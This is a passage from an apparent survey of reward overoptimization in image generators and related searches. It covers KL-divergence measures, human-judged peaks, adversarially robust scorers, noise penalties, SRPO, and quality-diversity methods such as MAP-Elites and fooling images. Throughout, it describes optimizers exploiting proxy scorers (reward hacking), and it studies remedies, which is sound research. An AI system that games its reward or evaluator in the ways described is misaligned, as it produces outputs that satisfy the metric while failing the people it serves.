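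The best of 201 random codes would be only about 2.7 standard deviations above average, and fewer than one random code in 10¹⁶ would match the step-by-step result. Although both searches score the same number of images, the KL divergence of the step-by-step search is 100 × (log 3 − 2/3), or 43 nats, which is ten times the 4.3 nats for the best of 201.

Real scores are not simple sums, and evolution usually changes several numbers at once, so a real run gains less from each image. It can even move a shorter distance than best-of-n if hardly any mutations raise the score and the search stays near its starting point. To measure the divergence, an experimenter would have to repeat the whole run from many random populations and estimate the distribution of the winners.

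*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports a similar difference with real pictures. Its generator builds each image piece by piece, so a search can keep and extend the most promising partial images. With budgets of up to 390 images, this kind of search reached a given score with far fewer images than random selection.

### The divergence of a single image

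If gradient ascent produces one particular image, the KL divergence from the generator's ordinary output is infinite, because a continuous distribution gives any exact image a probability of zero. Rounding makes the divergence finite but not useful, because its size then depends on how many decimal places are kept. The starting noise of FLUX has 65,536 numbers, so recording each one to one more decimal place adds 65,536 × log 10, or about 151,000 nats, without any further optimization.

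A finite value makes sense only for the whole procedure, applied to many random starts. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) trains a network that adds an adjustment f(z) to each starting noise z. As long as the adjustment changes smoothly with z,

KL ≈ ½ × average of |f(z)|².

If the network shifted every number in FLUX's noise by 0.01, the KL divergence between the shifted and original noise would be 3.3 nats, about the same as the divergence from choosing the best of 64 images. A shift of 0.1 would give 328 nats. The divergence between the resulting images cannot be larger than the divergence between the noises, because passing two distributions through the same generator never makes them easier to tell apart.

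The limit applies to the whole range of pictures rather than to each one, so it is consistent with the finding of Zhai and colleagues that two almost identical noises can produce very different pictures. A small adjustment might turn one dog into a cat and another cat into a dog, leaving the proportions of cats and dogs unchanged. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee that someone who asked for a dog will still get one.

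KL divergence is also harder to measure when researchers retrain a diffusion model. A language model gives the probability of each word or part of a word it writes, so experimenters can estimate the divergence directly from its answers. According to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the divergence between two diffusion models' final images has no closed formula. Researchers instead add up the divergences at every denoising step, which gives an upper limit because two models can take different routes to the same picture. Ten nats by this measure could therefore be a much smaller change than ten nats in a language model.

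### Steps, distances and the proxy score

Optimization steps are easy to count, but the counts mean little outside the experiment. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator's images began to collapse after about 160 steps of reinforcement learning, becoming severely oversaturated while the reward kept rising. Hong and colleagues' generator collapsed after about 1,200 steps.

Even with the same training method, each step can optimize some scorers more strongly than others. The method in *Pref-GRPO* compares several images made for the same prompt and divides the differences in score by the spread of the scores. When the scores are close together, this turns trivial differences into strong training signals. HPSv2 gave more closely spaced scores than another scorer, UnifiedReward, and the images from training with HPSv2 degraded earlier.

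Distance in the latent space is unreliable for the reason Zhai and colleagues found. Tang and colleagues use a related measure, how plausible the optimized noise is as a random draw, and try to keep it within the normal range for random noise. This helps detect noise that the generator cannot handle, but the scorer can still overrate a picture made from ordinary noise.

Zhai and colleagues preferred to measure the images themselves, using CMMD to compare them as a collection with 900 ordinary outputs. The distance was 0.281 for images from the noise search DNO and 0.063 for those from their own method, MIRA. Experimenters could apply CMMD to evolution, gradient search and best-of-n, but it relies on CLIP's representation of images, so it may miss changes that CLIP represents poorly. Zhai and colleagues also tracked an approximation to KL divergence, which grew steadily during DNO's search.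 Their estimate can be slightly negative, unlike a true KL divergence, so it is better for comparing runs than for measuring the divergence in nats.

The proxy score is the remaining candidate. Gao's team found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score than against KL divergence. We can roughly check this for images using a human evaluation by Xu and colleagues. They used ImageReward both to choose the best of 64 images and to retrain the generator, and people compared the results with the generator's ordinary output. The values in the predicted column come from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the average rise in score.

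| Method | Rise in ImageReward score | Predicted preference (%) | Actual preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.50 | 62 | 58 |
| Best of 64 | 1.23 | 77 | 73 |

Both methods fell about four points short of the prediction, so on this scale they look alike, and the score was only slightly inflated. But these are only two data points, both from fairly mild optimization.

The similarity seems to disappear when gradient search on the noise is unconstrained. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) selected images by aesthetic score, using 2,880 network runs per prompt, which at 30 runs per image is a choice among 96 images, or 3.6 nats. The aesthetic score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, and the held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.97 to 0.99. The unconstrained gradient search by Hwang and colleagues reached almost the same aesthetic score, 6.39,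 after 100 steps, but by then ImageReward had fallen from 0.830 to 0.399.

The comparison is loose because the prompts and settings differed, but it suggests that the proxy score is a fair way to compare the two searches only while both produce pictures that the generator might have made without the search. Gradient ascent can quickly start producing pictures that the generator would be unlikely to make.

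Without a common measure, it is hard to say which methods overoptimize most. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) suggests that methods with access to the scorer's gradients are more prone to reward hacking. As evidence, it cites people's preference for images from its own method, which doesn't use those gradients. But the gradient methods may just have been run further past their peaks. Separating the two explanations would require human ratings of each method's images at several stages of optimization.

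### Human judgements at several levels of pressure

Most image studies ask people about only one optimized version. *Z-Reward*, for example, tracked its reward throughout training but compared a single trained generator with the original. The closest image equivalent of Stiennon and colleagues' curve comes from Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*. They retrained a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that makes a picture in only a few steps, and varied the weight β on the penalty for moving away from the original. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient in Gao's formulas.)

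People's preference was highest at β = 10⁻⁴. With weaker penalties, the reward model's predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell. This is overoptimization in the strict sense, measured with human judges. But Gao's formulas use distance, and β is a setting whose effect depends on the scale of the reward. The experiment therefore shows that a peak exists but not the distance at which it occurs.

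Human labels also exist for milder selection. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) generated 50 images for each of 550 prompts, and three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. The researchers ranked the images with CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore. They measured average precision, which is high when the top-ranked images are ones people judged to match. For prompts that combined two objects, PickScore's average precision rose from 0.741 for the top 25 images to 0.811 for the top 10 and 0.848 for the top 5.

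The figure rose similarly for all four scorers and all three types of prompt. Picking at random from the top half, fifth or tenth of a generator's images corresponds to 0.7, 1.6 or 2.3 nats, so people's judgements show no sign of a peak up to 2.3 nats. However, people were judging how well the images matched the prompt, not how beautiful they were. When Kim and colleagues retrained a generator too far on each of the same four scorers, examples of its images matched the prompt less well and had lower fidelity. Scorers that help a mild search can evidently still do harm in a strong one.

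A different kind of curve fits image search very well. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) generated 39,816 images and simulated a program that keeps trying until an automatic checker accepts a picture. A formula for repeated tries matched the measured accuracy to within 0.007 at every budget, for four generators and two checkers. Most of the gain came within two or three attempts, and PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores stayed level or rose slightly.

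There is no reason to expect this curve to turn down, because the program does not look for the highest score. If the checker accepts half of all pictures, the distribution of accepted pictures is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original, no matter how many attempts the program makes. The formula's success is therefore weak evidence about searches that keep pushing a score upwards.

Other image experiments vary the KL penalty but measure quality with automatic scorers. *PRDP* (2024) retrained Stable Diffusion on the aesthetic score, and stronger penalties led to higher held-out scores from HPSv2 and PickScore. *GARDO* (2025) also found that a penalty improved held-out scores, but the proxy reward ended more than 10 points lower for the same computation. Both papers compare runs after equal training, when a penalized generator has had less chance to exploit the scorer.

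*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) instead compared runs that had reached similar rewards, and found similar reward hacking with and without the penalty. These results are compatible if the penalty mainly slows the search. That would match what Gao's team found in language models, where the penalty acted like early stopping.

### Different judges and different outputs

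A gold model always ranks the same pair of images the same way, but people disagree. In the test sets for the preference models, two people made the same choice only 65 to 78 per cent of the time. If preference for the optimized images fell from 60 to 55 per cent between two stages of a search, an experimenter would need nearly 800 independent judgements at each stage for the drop to be twice its standard error. Hall and Yaman had 310 judgements for each set of evolved images.

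Averaging the ratings of viewers who disagree can also hide a peak. If one viewer likes the pictures best after 50 steps and another after 300, their average may stay almost flat in between, even though each viewer's ratings clearly decline after their own peak. Scores from a single gold model aren't averaged across viewers, which is one reason to expect its curves to be sharper than people's.

The two fields also optimize different things. Gao's reinforcement learning runs changed a model that answers many prompts, and each point on the curve is an average over its answers. Noise optimization produces one picture for one prompt. Picture quality may drop suddenly in each search, at a different step each time, while the average over many searches still declines smoothly. That average would be a poor guide to when to stop a particular search.

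Some harm, however, is visible only across many images. In *Flash-BoN* (2026), selecting images by ImageReward raised that score from 0.33 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, and the score barely changed for the rest of the five-minute budget. The selected images tended towards one narrow style whatever the prompt.

Image search can also produce a result with no close counterpart in ordinary text. The smallest edit to a sentence changes a letter, but a search can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. The proxy score then climbs while the true judgement stays level from the start, with no early gain or peak. For example, CLIP's score for "cat" rose on a picture that still showed a dog.

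### Which features carry over

Image search often improves quality early on when the scorer suits the task. Even selecting on the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, can help a little. In the experiment with 96 candidates, the average grade from a language-model judge rose from 84.3 to 86.0. Further optimization tends to widen the gap between the proxy score and the held-out judge's score, and in some cases quality then falls. Shekhar and Zhang found such a decline with human judges, and Hwang and colleagues found one with other scorers.

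The coefficients do not carry over to image search, because Gao's α measures the early gain in standard deviations of one gold model's scores, while a study with human judges usually produces percentages that cannot exceed 100. The size of the decline varies even between language experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the shape of Gao's curves with openly available models, but the best-of-n decline was easy to see only when a quarter of the training labels were made noisy. An image experiment that finds no decline among a few hundred candidates may not have searched far enough.

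The location of the peak does not carry over either. Gao's team found that two language models of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but image generators can differ much more. In Roziere and colleagues' experiments, Koncept512 was used to pick cat images from 300 candidates, a search of 4.7 nats, and people preferred the chosen images about 84 per cent of the time. Pokémon drawings picked in the same way from 20 candidates, a search of 2.0 nats, lost all 24 comparisons.

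## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

The language-model formulas can't predict when an image search should stop, so developers have tried to make the search safer by training the scorer to resist attack, restricting what the search can change, combining several scorers, or collecting new human ratings. Human judges have confirmed improvements from robust classifiers, rewards based on the difference between two scores, targets set separately for each prompt, and a well-chosen limit on how far training moves the generator. The evidence for the other remedies comes from other predictors or from theory.

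### Training the scorer against attacks

A scorer can be accurate and still send a gradient search in meaningless directions. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that one can change a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training error. Ordinary training therefore does little to make the gradients meaningful, but adversarial training does more. At each step, it looks for a tiny change to a training image that makes the network misclassify it, then trains the network on the altered image with the correct label.

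Kawar and colleagues tested this on classifier guidance, which works like CLIP guidance but steers a diffusion model towards a category, such as "hen", instead of a text prompt. They generated 200 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same category and random seed, but an ordinary classifier guided one and an adversarially trained classifier guided the other. Raters chose which image was more realistic and better matched the category. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4 per cent favoured the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4 per cent favoured the ordinary one, and the rest favoured neither.

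Among people who expressed a preference, that is a win rate of about 55 per cent, a modest gain. The images also became slightly less varied. The generator's measured coverage of the range of real photographs fell from 0.59 to 0.56, compared with 0.65 without guidance.

The classifier recognised objects and did not predict taste, but the same method works on CLIP, which many taste predictors are built on. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) looked for small changes to a picture that lowered its similarity to its own caption, then trained CLIP's image network to restore the match. The changes averaged about one step on the usual 0–255 colour scale. They used the new CLIP in CLIPDraw, which draws with curved strokes, on 100 prompts. In the table, a separate CLIP model matched each drawing to one of the 100 prompts.

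| CLIP used in the search | Score averaged over altered copies? | Aesthetic score | Prompt identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 3.70 | 1 |
| Adversarially trained | No | 3.98 | 32 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 4.14 | 70 |
| Adversarially trained | Yes | 4.31 | 72 |

Averaging over altered copies helped more than adversarial training, and it requires no retraining. Using both gave the best results, though by this measure adversarial training added little to averaging. The added benefit was larger when measured with a different CLIP model. Among searches that used averaging, adversarial training raised correct identifications from 31 to 52 per cent. All the models used to score the drawings, including the aesthetic predictor, are built on CLIP, and no people rated the drawings.

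The same researchers, Ganz and Elad, later added a second kind of training in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2025). They repeatedly ran a gradient search against their model, CLIP-JEM, and trained it to score the resulting images low and real photographs high. This resembles the retraining loop from evolutionary art, but the search runs as part of training.

CLIP-JEM and the earlier method both search directly over pixels, where ordinary CLIP fails badly. The comparison between them used FID, the statistical distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. With networks of the same size, the earlier method scored 82.0, or 47.6 when it also averaged over altered copies of the image, and CLIP-JEM scored 26.7 without averaging. The earlier method with averaging had the highest CLIP score of the three, so choosing by CLIP score alone would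 have selected less realistic pictures. CLIP-JEM's pictures were still much further from real photographs than those of good dedicated generators, some of which score around 9 to 13.

CLIP-JEM also resisted deliberate attack. When Ganz and Elad altered images by at most two colour steps, ordinary CLIP gave random noise a higher score (0.30) than successfully edited photographs (0.21). CLIP-JEM still scored the photographs about twice as high as the noise.

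Making a model robust need not make it worse at matching human perception. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP models with people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. Adversarial training raised one model's agreement with people from 85.1 to 91.1 per cent, and from 0 to 71.8 per cent under attack. These are judgements of similarity rather than beauty.

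One of Croce and colleagues' training methods keeps an attacked image's vector close to the vector that the original CLIP gave the clean image. The LAION predictor is a linear function of CLIP's vector, so it could probably run on a robust version of the same CLIP model without retraining. If an attack moves the vector by at most η, the aesthetic score can change by at most η times the length of the weight vector w. This limits what invisible changes can achieve, but it would not stop a search from making the colours garish, because that change is large and visible.

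### Keeping the starting noise random

To keep a search from pushing the starting noise outside the range the generator handles well, Hwang and colleagues add a penalty for noise that no longer looks random. Its first two terms are

|average of x| and |√(average of x²) − 1|,

where x runs over all the numbers in the noise. Both are close to zero for properly random noise.

A third term penalizes patterns in the numbers. The program shuffles the numbers and applies a Fourier transform, which splits them into waves of different frequencies. In random noise, no frequency dominates, and the scaled strengths of the waves should average about 0.875. The term measures how far the average of each group of 16 waves is from that value. It uses group averages because the strengths of individual waves vary even in real noise. The full penalty is the sum of the first two terms plus 25 times the third.

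The table shows the results of 500 steps of search on the LAION score.

| Constraint on the noise | Aesthetic score (optimized) | ImageReward (held out) | HPSv2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 5.99 | 0.830 | 0.2958 |
| None | 8.11 | 0.346 | 0.2641 |
| Length only | 8.15 | 0.775 | 0.2883 |
| Frequency of extreme values only | 8.05 | 0.804 | 0.2920 |
| Full penalty | 8.44 | 0.840 | 0.2927 |

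The full penalty prevented nearly all the damage measured by the held-out judges, allowed a higher aesthetic score, and added little to the running time. But the two simpler constraints also prevented most of the damage. The held-out scores ended almost exactly where they began, while the aesthetic score rose by about 2.5 points. Either the pictures became more beautiful in a way the held-out judges don't measure, or the increase was mostly score inflation.

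No people rated these pictures. Hwang and colleagues caution that a low penalty does not guarantee normal noise. One likely reason is that shuffling makes even a regular pattern, such as a checkerboard, look random.

### Limiting KL divergence and stopping early

The best evidence from human judgments that KL penalties help in image generation is Shekhar and Zhang's experiment, in which people preferred images made with a moderate penalty to those made with weaker ones. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, a penalty acted like stopping training early, so a developer could get equally good answers by training without one and stopping at the right point.

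Gao's training method already restrained the model mildly by penalising large moves away from a recent version of it. This penalty seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on distance from the original model, and Gao and colleagues don't know why.

Early stopping is simple to apply but requires a judge that can detect the peak. Gao's formulas can help decide whether to err toward stopping too early or too late. If training stops at c times the distance d at which the peak occurs, the share of the maximum gain that remains is c(1 − log c) for reinforcement learning and c(2 − c) for best-of-n, whatever the values of α and β.

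| Stopping distance | Gain kept, reinforcement learning (%) | Gain kept, best-of-n (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the peak distance | 85 | 75 |
| At the peak | 100 | 100 |
| Twice the peak distance | 61 | 0 |

Stopping too early therefore does less harm than stopping too late by the same factor. Nobody has fitted these formulas to images, but the advice should hold wherever the curve has a similar shape. Stopping early doesn't correct the scorer's errors, so it misses the improvement that a better scorer would have allowed.

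### Using several scorers

Averaging several scorers cancels some of their errors. Suppose that each of k scorers has errors of variance V, and that any two scorers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average then has an error variance of

V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five scorers with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single scorer's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers cuts the variance only to three-fifths, and adding more scorers can't bring it below half.

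Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of language reward models. They combined the models' scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty when their scores differed. Measured by a gold model, the last two methods nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n, and in reinforcement learning they worked best with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble can share the same errors.

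Developers of image generators more often combine scorers that measure different things. Hong and colleagues added an object detector to HPS, but this only partly reduced overoptimization because neither scorer reliably penalised structural errors such as extra limbs.

They therefore built ArtifactReward, a scorer for that fault alone. They took a general model that can answer questions about images and asked it whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". A program repeatedly revised the question based on the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images. The final version covers odd lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

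ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs and tied on two, an accuracy of 80 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for ImageReward. Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the training reward. The table shows GPT-4o's scores for the larger of their two generators on the WISE benchmark.

| Training reward | Fit to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
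| None (original generator) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Simply adding the detector to HPS turned its loss of realism into a small gain. ArtifactReward raised realism much further but lowered the aesthetic rating compared with HPS alone. With the smaller generator, realism also rose, from 0.452 to 0.576, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, exaggerated colour probably inflated GPT-4o's ratings of the HPS images too.

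Results on two other benchmarks were mostly similar, though on one of them, adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector slightly lowered the larger generator's score for visual quality. Models did the scoring on all three benchmarks. ArtifactReward is itself a model that answers questions about images, so it may miss some of the same flaws as the scoring models, and only human ratings could rule that out.

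### Rewarding the difference between two scores

The developers of SRPO, introduced in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), argue that mixing scorers only trades one bias against another. By their account, HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed areas. Their method uses one scorer twice. It scores each image against the prompt with a desirable phrase added, such as "realistic photo", and again with an undesirable one, such as "CG render". The reward is the difference:

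reward = e · (c₁ − c₂),

where e is the image's vector and c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of the two texts. If extra redness raises both scores equally, it cancels out, and the search gains nothing by adding it.

The team trained FLUX with HPSv2.1 as the scorer. Trained annotators, five per prompt, then rated images for 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of ratings that were "excellent". Direct-Align is the team's own training method with an ordinary reward, and DanceGRPO is an earlier reinforcement learning method.

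| Generator | HPSv2.1 score | ImageReward score | Realism (%) | Aesthetics (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 1.115 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 1.223 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

Of these remedies, SRPO has the strongest result in human evaluation. The two methods that maximized the ordinary score raised it but produced fewer excellent images than the original generator. SRPO left the score unchanged, but people liked its images far more. ImageReward, which none of the methods optimized, would have ranked SRPO well below the two methods whose images people liked less, so a held-out predictor can miss a large improvement as well as a failure.

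Some of SRPO's advantage in realism comes from using a reward that explicitly targeted realism, which the ordinary reward did not. Counting only "excellent" ratings also gives little information about how the other images compared. SRPO's training took 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO, and needed no new human ratings.

The main limit is that the scorer has to recognize the added phrases. "Painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2's training prompts, worked best, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" led to grid-like artifacts. A pure aesthetic predictor takes no text input, so the team instead subtracted the score of a slightly noisy copy of the image. They report that this also reduced reward hacking, but their evidence is example pictures rather than ratings.

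### Setting a target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues also keep the search from aiming for scores that the generator can reach only by exploiting the scoring models. Before training, they generate many images for each prompt, score them with several models, and keep those that no other image beats. If three images score A (8, 5), B (6, 7) and C (5, 4), for example, A and B each beat C on both scores, but neither beats the other on both, so A and B form the "Pareto front". Training then pulls weaker images towards the front, matching them to its members to minimize the total distance between their scores.

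The targets are scores that the generator has already achieved for that prompt. For scorers that predict human choices well, the method keeps adding better images to the front during training. Ba and colleagues treat CLIP and HPS as weak scorers because they predicted 60 and 73 per cent of human choices on two datasets, compared with about 88 per cent for the two strong scorers. GPT-4o checks the images for early signs of damage. When it finds any, the program drops the weak scorer responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

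With two scorers, 48 per cent of the new images beat the baseline on both, 11 percentage points more than with competing methods. With four scorers, 17 per cent beat it on all four. If each scorer independently had a 50 per cent chance of favouring the new image, those figures would be 25 and 6 per cent. People also preferred the method's images nearly 80 per cent of the time.

The method takes more computing because it needs many images per prompt, several scorers and a general model to supervise them. It also doesn't protect against a picture that every scorer overrates, because such a picture would join the front and become a target.

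### Collecting fresh human ratings

All these methods work with human preferences that someone collected before the search began. The alternative is to stop now and then, ask people about the new outputs, and train a new scorer. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

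Retraining improves on a single round over the same distance by βd log k. It does not change the part of the gain that depends on α, so it would not remove inflation from random error.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, values invented for illustration, one round of optimization, stopped when the gold score peaks, raises that score by 1.36 standard deviations. Splitting the same distance into two rounds raises it by 2.30, into four rounds by 3.24, and into eight rounds by 4.19. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.94.

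The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together, but neither assumption is certain. Later rounds may have fewer easy improvements left, and the formula must fail for very short rounds, so k can't grow indefinitely. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment, so the prediction has not been confirmed with human judges or a gold model.

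Labeling could take a lot of work. Gao's reward models barely beat chance with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, so each round would need at least that many new ones. Eight rounds would then take 16,000 comparisons, or about 130 hours at half a minute each. If each round instead used a new set the size of ImageReward's training set, eight rounds would take 1.1 million comparisons and more than 9,000 hours. Reusing old comparisons would reduce the work, but splitting a fixed number of labels among more rounds would make each scorer less accurate and could cancel the benefit.

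Retraining took little effort in evolutionary art because no one had to label the images by hand, but retraining a taste predictor requires people to judge the pictures. The most efficient approach may be to ask them about specific faults that the search has just produced, as Hong and colleagues did with about 200 images, instead of collecting general preferences again.

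## Does searching for variety as well as quality avoid the problem?

The remedies described so far change the scorer or restrict the search. Quality-diversity search instead keeps a high-scoring picture of every kind, not just the highest-scoring picture overall. This stops one style from taking over, but within each kind the search still favours pictures that the scorer overrates.

### One winner in each cell

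A widely used version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible outputs into cells by features the user chooses, such as a picture's subject or brightness.

1. Create some random items and put each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick a stored item at random and make an altered copy.
3. Score the copy and find its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, or the copy outscores the item there, store the copy. Otherwise discard it.
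5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the search has three cells, one for each subject, and has produced a natural-looking picture and a garish one for each. The table gives the predictor's score, with people's average rating in brackets.

| Cell (invented data) | Natural-looking picture | Garish picture |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 6.6 (6.8) | 8.4 (5.1) |
| Portrait | 6.0 (6.5) | 7.7 (4.8) |
| Abstract | 4.4 (6.7) | 5.8 (4.4) |

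An ordinary search would end with near-copies of the garish landscape, while MAP-Elites returns pictures of three different subjects. The predictor underrates abstract art, but abstract pictures survive because they compete only with each other. Within each cell, however, the garish picture still gets the highest score. People rate the three winners 4.8 on average, whereas the natural-looking pictures would have averaged 6.7.

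Dividing the candidates among cells weakens selection, but not by much. In the earlier example with bell-curve errors, splitting 1,000 independent candidates equally among ten cells would reduce the inflation only from 2.3 to 1.8 points. MAP-Elites also breeds new candidates from the winners in each cell, so a feature that fools the predictor in one cell can spread to others.

The cells guarantee variety only in the features that define them. All three winners above are garish.

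Within those limits, the approach does reduce repetition. *Seeding Diversity into AI Art* (2022) reports that, with a related algorithm, even a simple measure of visual difference helped counter a GAN's drift towards similar images. Making variety one of several goals, without separate cells, can fail to prevent repetition. In *Crafting Generative Art through Genetic Improvement*, Fredericks, Bobeldyk and Moore (2024) evolved drawing programs on up to six goals, including differences between images, a range of techniques, and a classifier's judgement of whether an image was art. Even with all six goals, single drawing techniques spread through the population.

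### Confident labels for unrecognisable pictures

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used MAP-Elites to evolve images for every category that an image classifier could assign. Each category was a cell, and the classifier's confidence measured quality. Every new image competed in all the cells.

They tested a classifier of handwritten digits and AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. Some searches changed individual pixels, while others evolved compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), small networks that turn each point's position into a colour and tend to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

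| Classifier | What evolved | Generations | Median confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99 |
| Digits | CPPNs | 200 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet objects | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59 |
| ImageNet objects | CPPNs | 5,000 | 88.11 |

AlexNet's median confidence was slightly higher for the CPPN images than for real photographs it classified correctly, where it was 86.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures but judged many of the images unrecognisable, though some made sense once a viewer knew the label.

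The images also varied widely, so a lack of variety was not the problem. A picture could win its cell with just the features that distinguish one category from the rest. The winning "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. Many pictures repeated a feature many times, and removing some copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly.

The drawing method did not cause the problem either, because users of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, had evolved CPPNs that produced images both people and AlexNet could recognise.

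A second classifier was more useful for checking the results than for guiding the search. GoogLeNet, a network of a different design, gave the same top label to only 17 per cent of the images evolved for AlexNet, so using it as a held-out check would have exposed most of the failures. A second network with AlexNet's design gave the same top label to about 64 per cent. When Nguyen and colleagues instead evolved images on the average confidence of three networks, the search still found images that scored at least 90 per cent in 231 of the 1,000 categories.

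They also retrained the classifiers with the evolved images in a new "fooling" category. Fifteen rounds of retraining gave the digit classifier no lasting protection. For the ImageNet classifier, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the fooling category. It had learned to reject the look of CPPN images in general, including ones people chose.

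### The same method in an art exhibition

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune called the combination of a diversity-seeking evolutionary algorithm and a deep network that judges its results an "Innovation Engine". Lehman, Risi and Clune write in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* that the first version combined MAP-Elites, CPPNs and the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Essentially the same design had produced the fooling images, but the Innovation Engines work emphasised the many pictures that resembled creative depictions of real objects.

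The team entered some of the images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The jury accepted 35.5 per cent of all entries and gave awards to 21.3 per cent, including this one. The result shows the search produced some pictures that people would accept as art. It is weak evidence that the classifier can judge art, because the team chose which images to submit and about one entry in five won an award. The jury also had no reason to care whether a picture matched its category, so an unconvincing picture of a starfish could still succeed as an abstract design.

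Lehman and colleagues extended the method to three-dimensional objects and tested it with outside judges. The program drew each object from six angles and multiplied the classifier's confidences, so an object could not win by looking right from only one side. Averaging over altered copies in FuseDream has a similar effect. Repetition still raised scores, and some winners consisted of several bananas or matchsticks.

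In an online survey, 23 people ranked three images by their resemblance to a named category. The classifier had assigned one object to that category with over 95 per cent confidence and another with about 20 per cent, and had confidently assigned the third to a different category. People's rankings generally matched the classifier's, and in none of the 20 questions did they collectively put the third image first. The high scores therefore reflected some resemblance that people could see, although the survey covered only categories where the search had reached high confidence, and choosing the best match for a given name is much easier than recognising an object without one.

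### Language models as judges of stories and poems

ImageNet's categories are a crude measure of variety. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models to judge both quality and variety. In one task, a model wrote short stories about a spy and a politician, modelling each new story on stored ones. The quality score depended on the probability a second model gave to "yes" relative to "no" when asked about the story's quality or relevance. The second model's answer to a question about romance or horror determined which of 20 cells the story went into.

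To check the model's judgements, six co-authors and colleagues rated texts from 1 to 5 and sorted them into categories, without knowing which method had produced each text. The model agreed with a person about the category 73 per cent of the time, as often as two people agreed with each other.

People's quality ratings rose with the model's score over most of the range, but were unrelated to it among texts scoring from 0.995 to 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking. This is a problem for MAP-Elites, which keeps only the highest-scoring text in each cell.

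The table compares the method with simpler ones. Each average comes from 15 texts, and the score in the last column is higher for sets in which people found good texts of every kind.

| Method | Average human rating | Human quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Same three example texts every time, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| The same examples in shuffled order, no search | 3.50 | 0.696 |
| Search that keeps every text | 3.30 | 0.606 |
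| Search for quality alone | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Quality-diversity search | 3.90 | 0.772 |

People gave the highest ratings to texts produced without any search. They rated texts from the search for quality alone lower than texts from the search for quality and variety, which might mean that the cells limited the drop in ratings. But merely shuffling the examples lowered the rating as much as the quality-only search did, and each method had only 15 texts, so the difference could easily have another cause.

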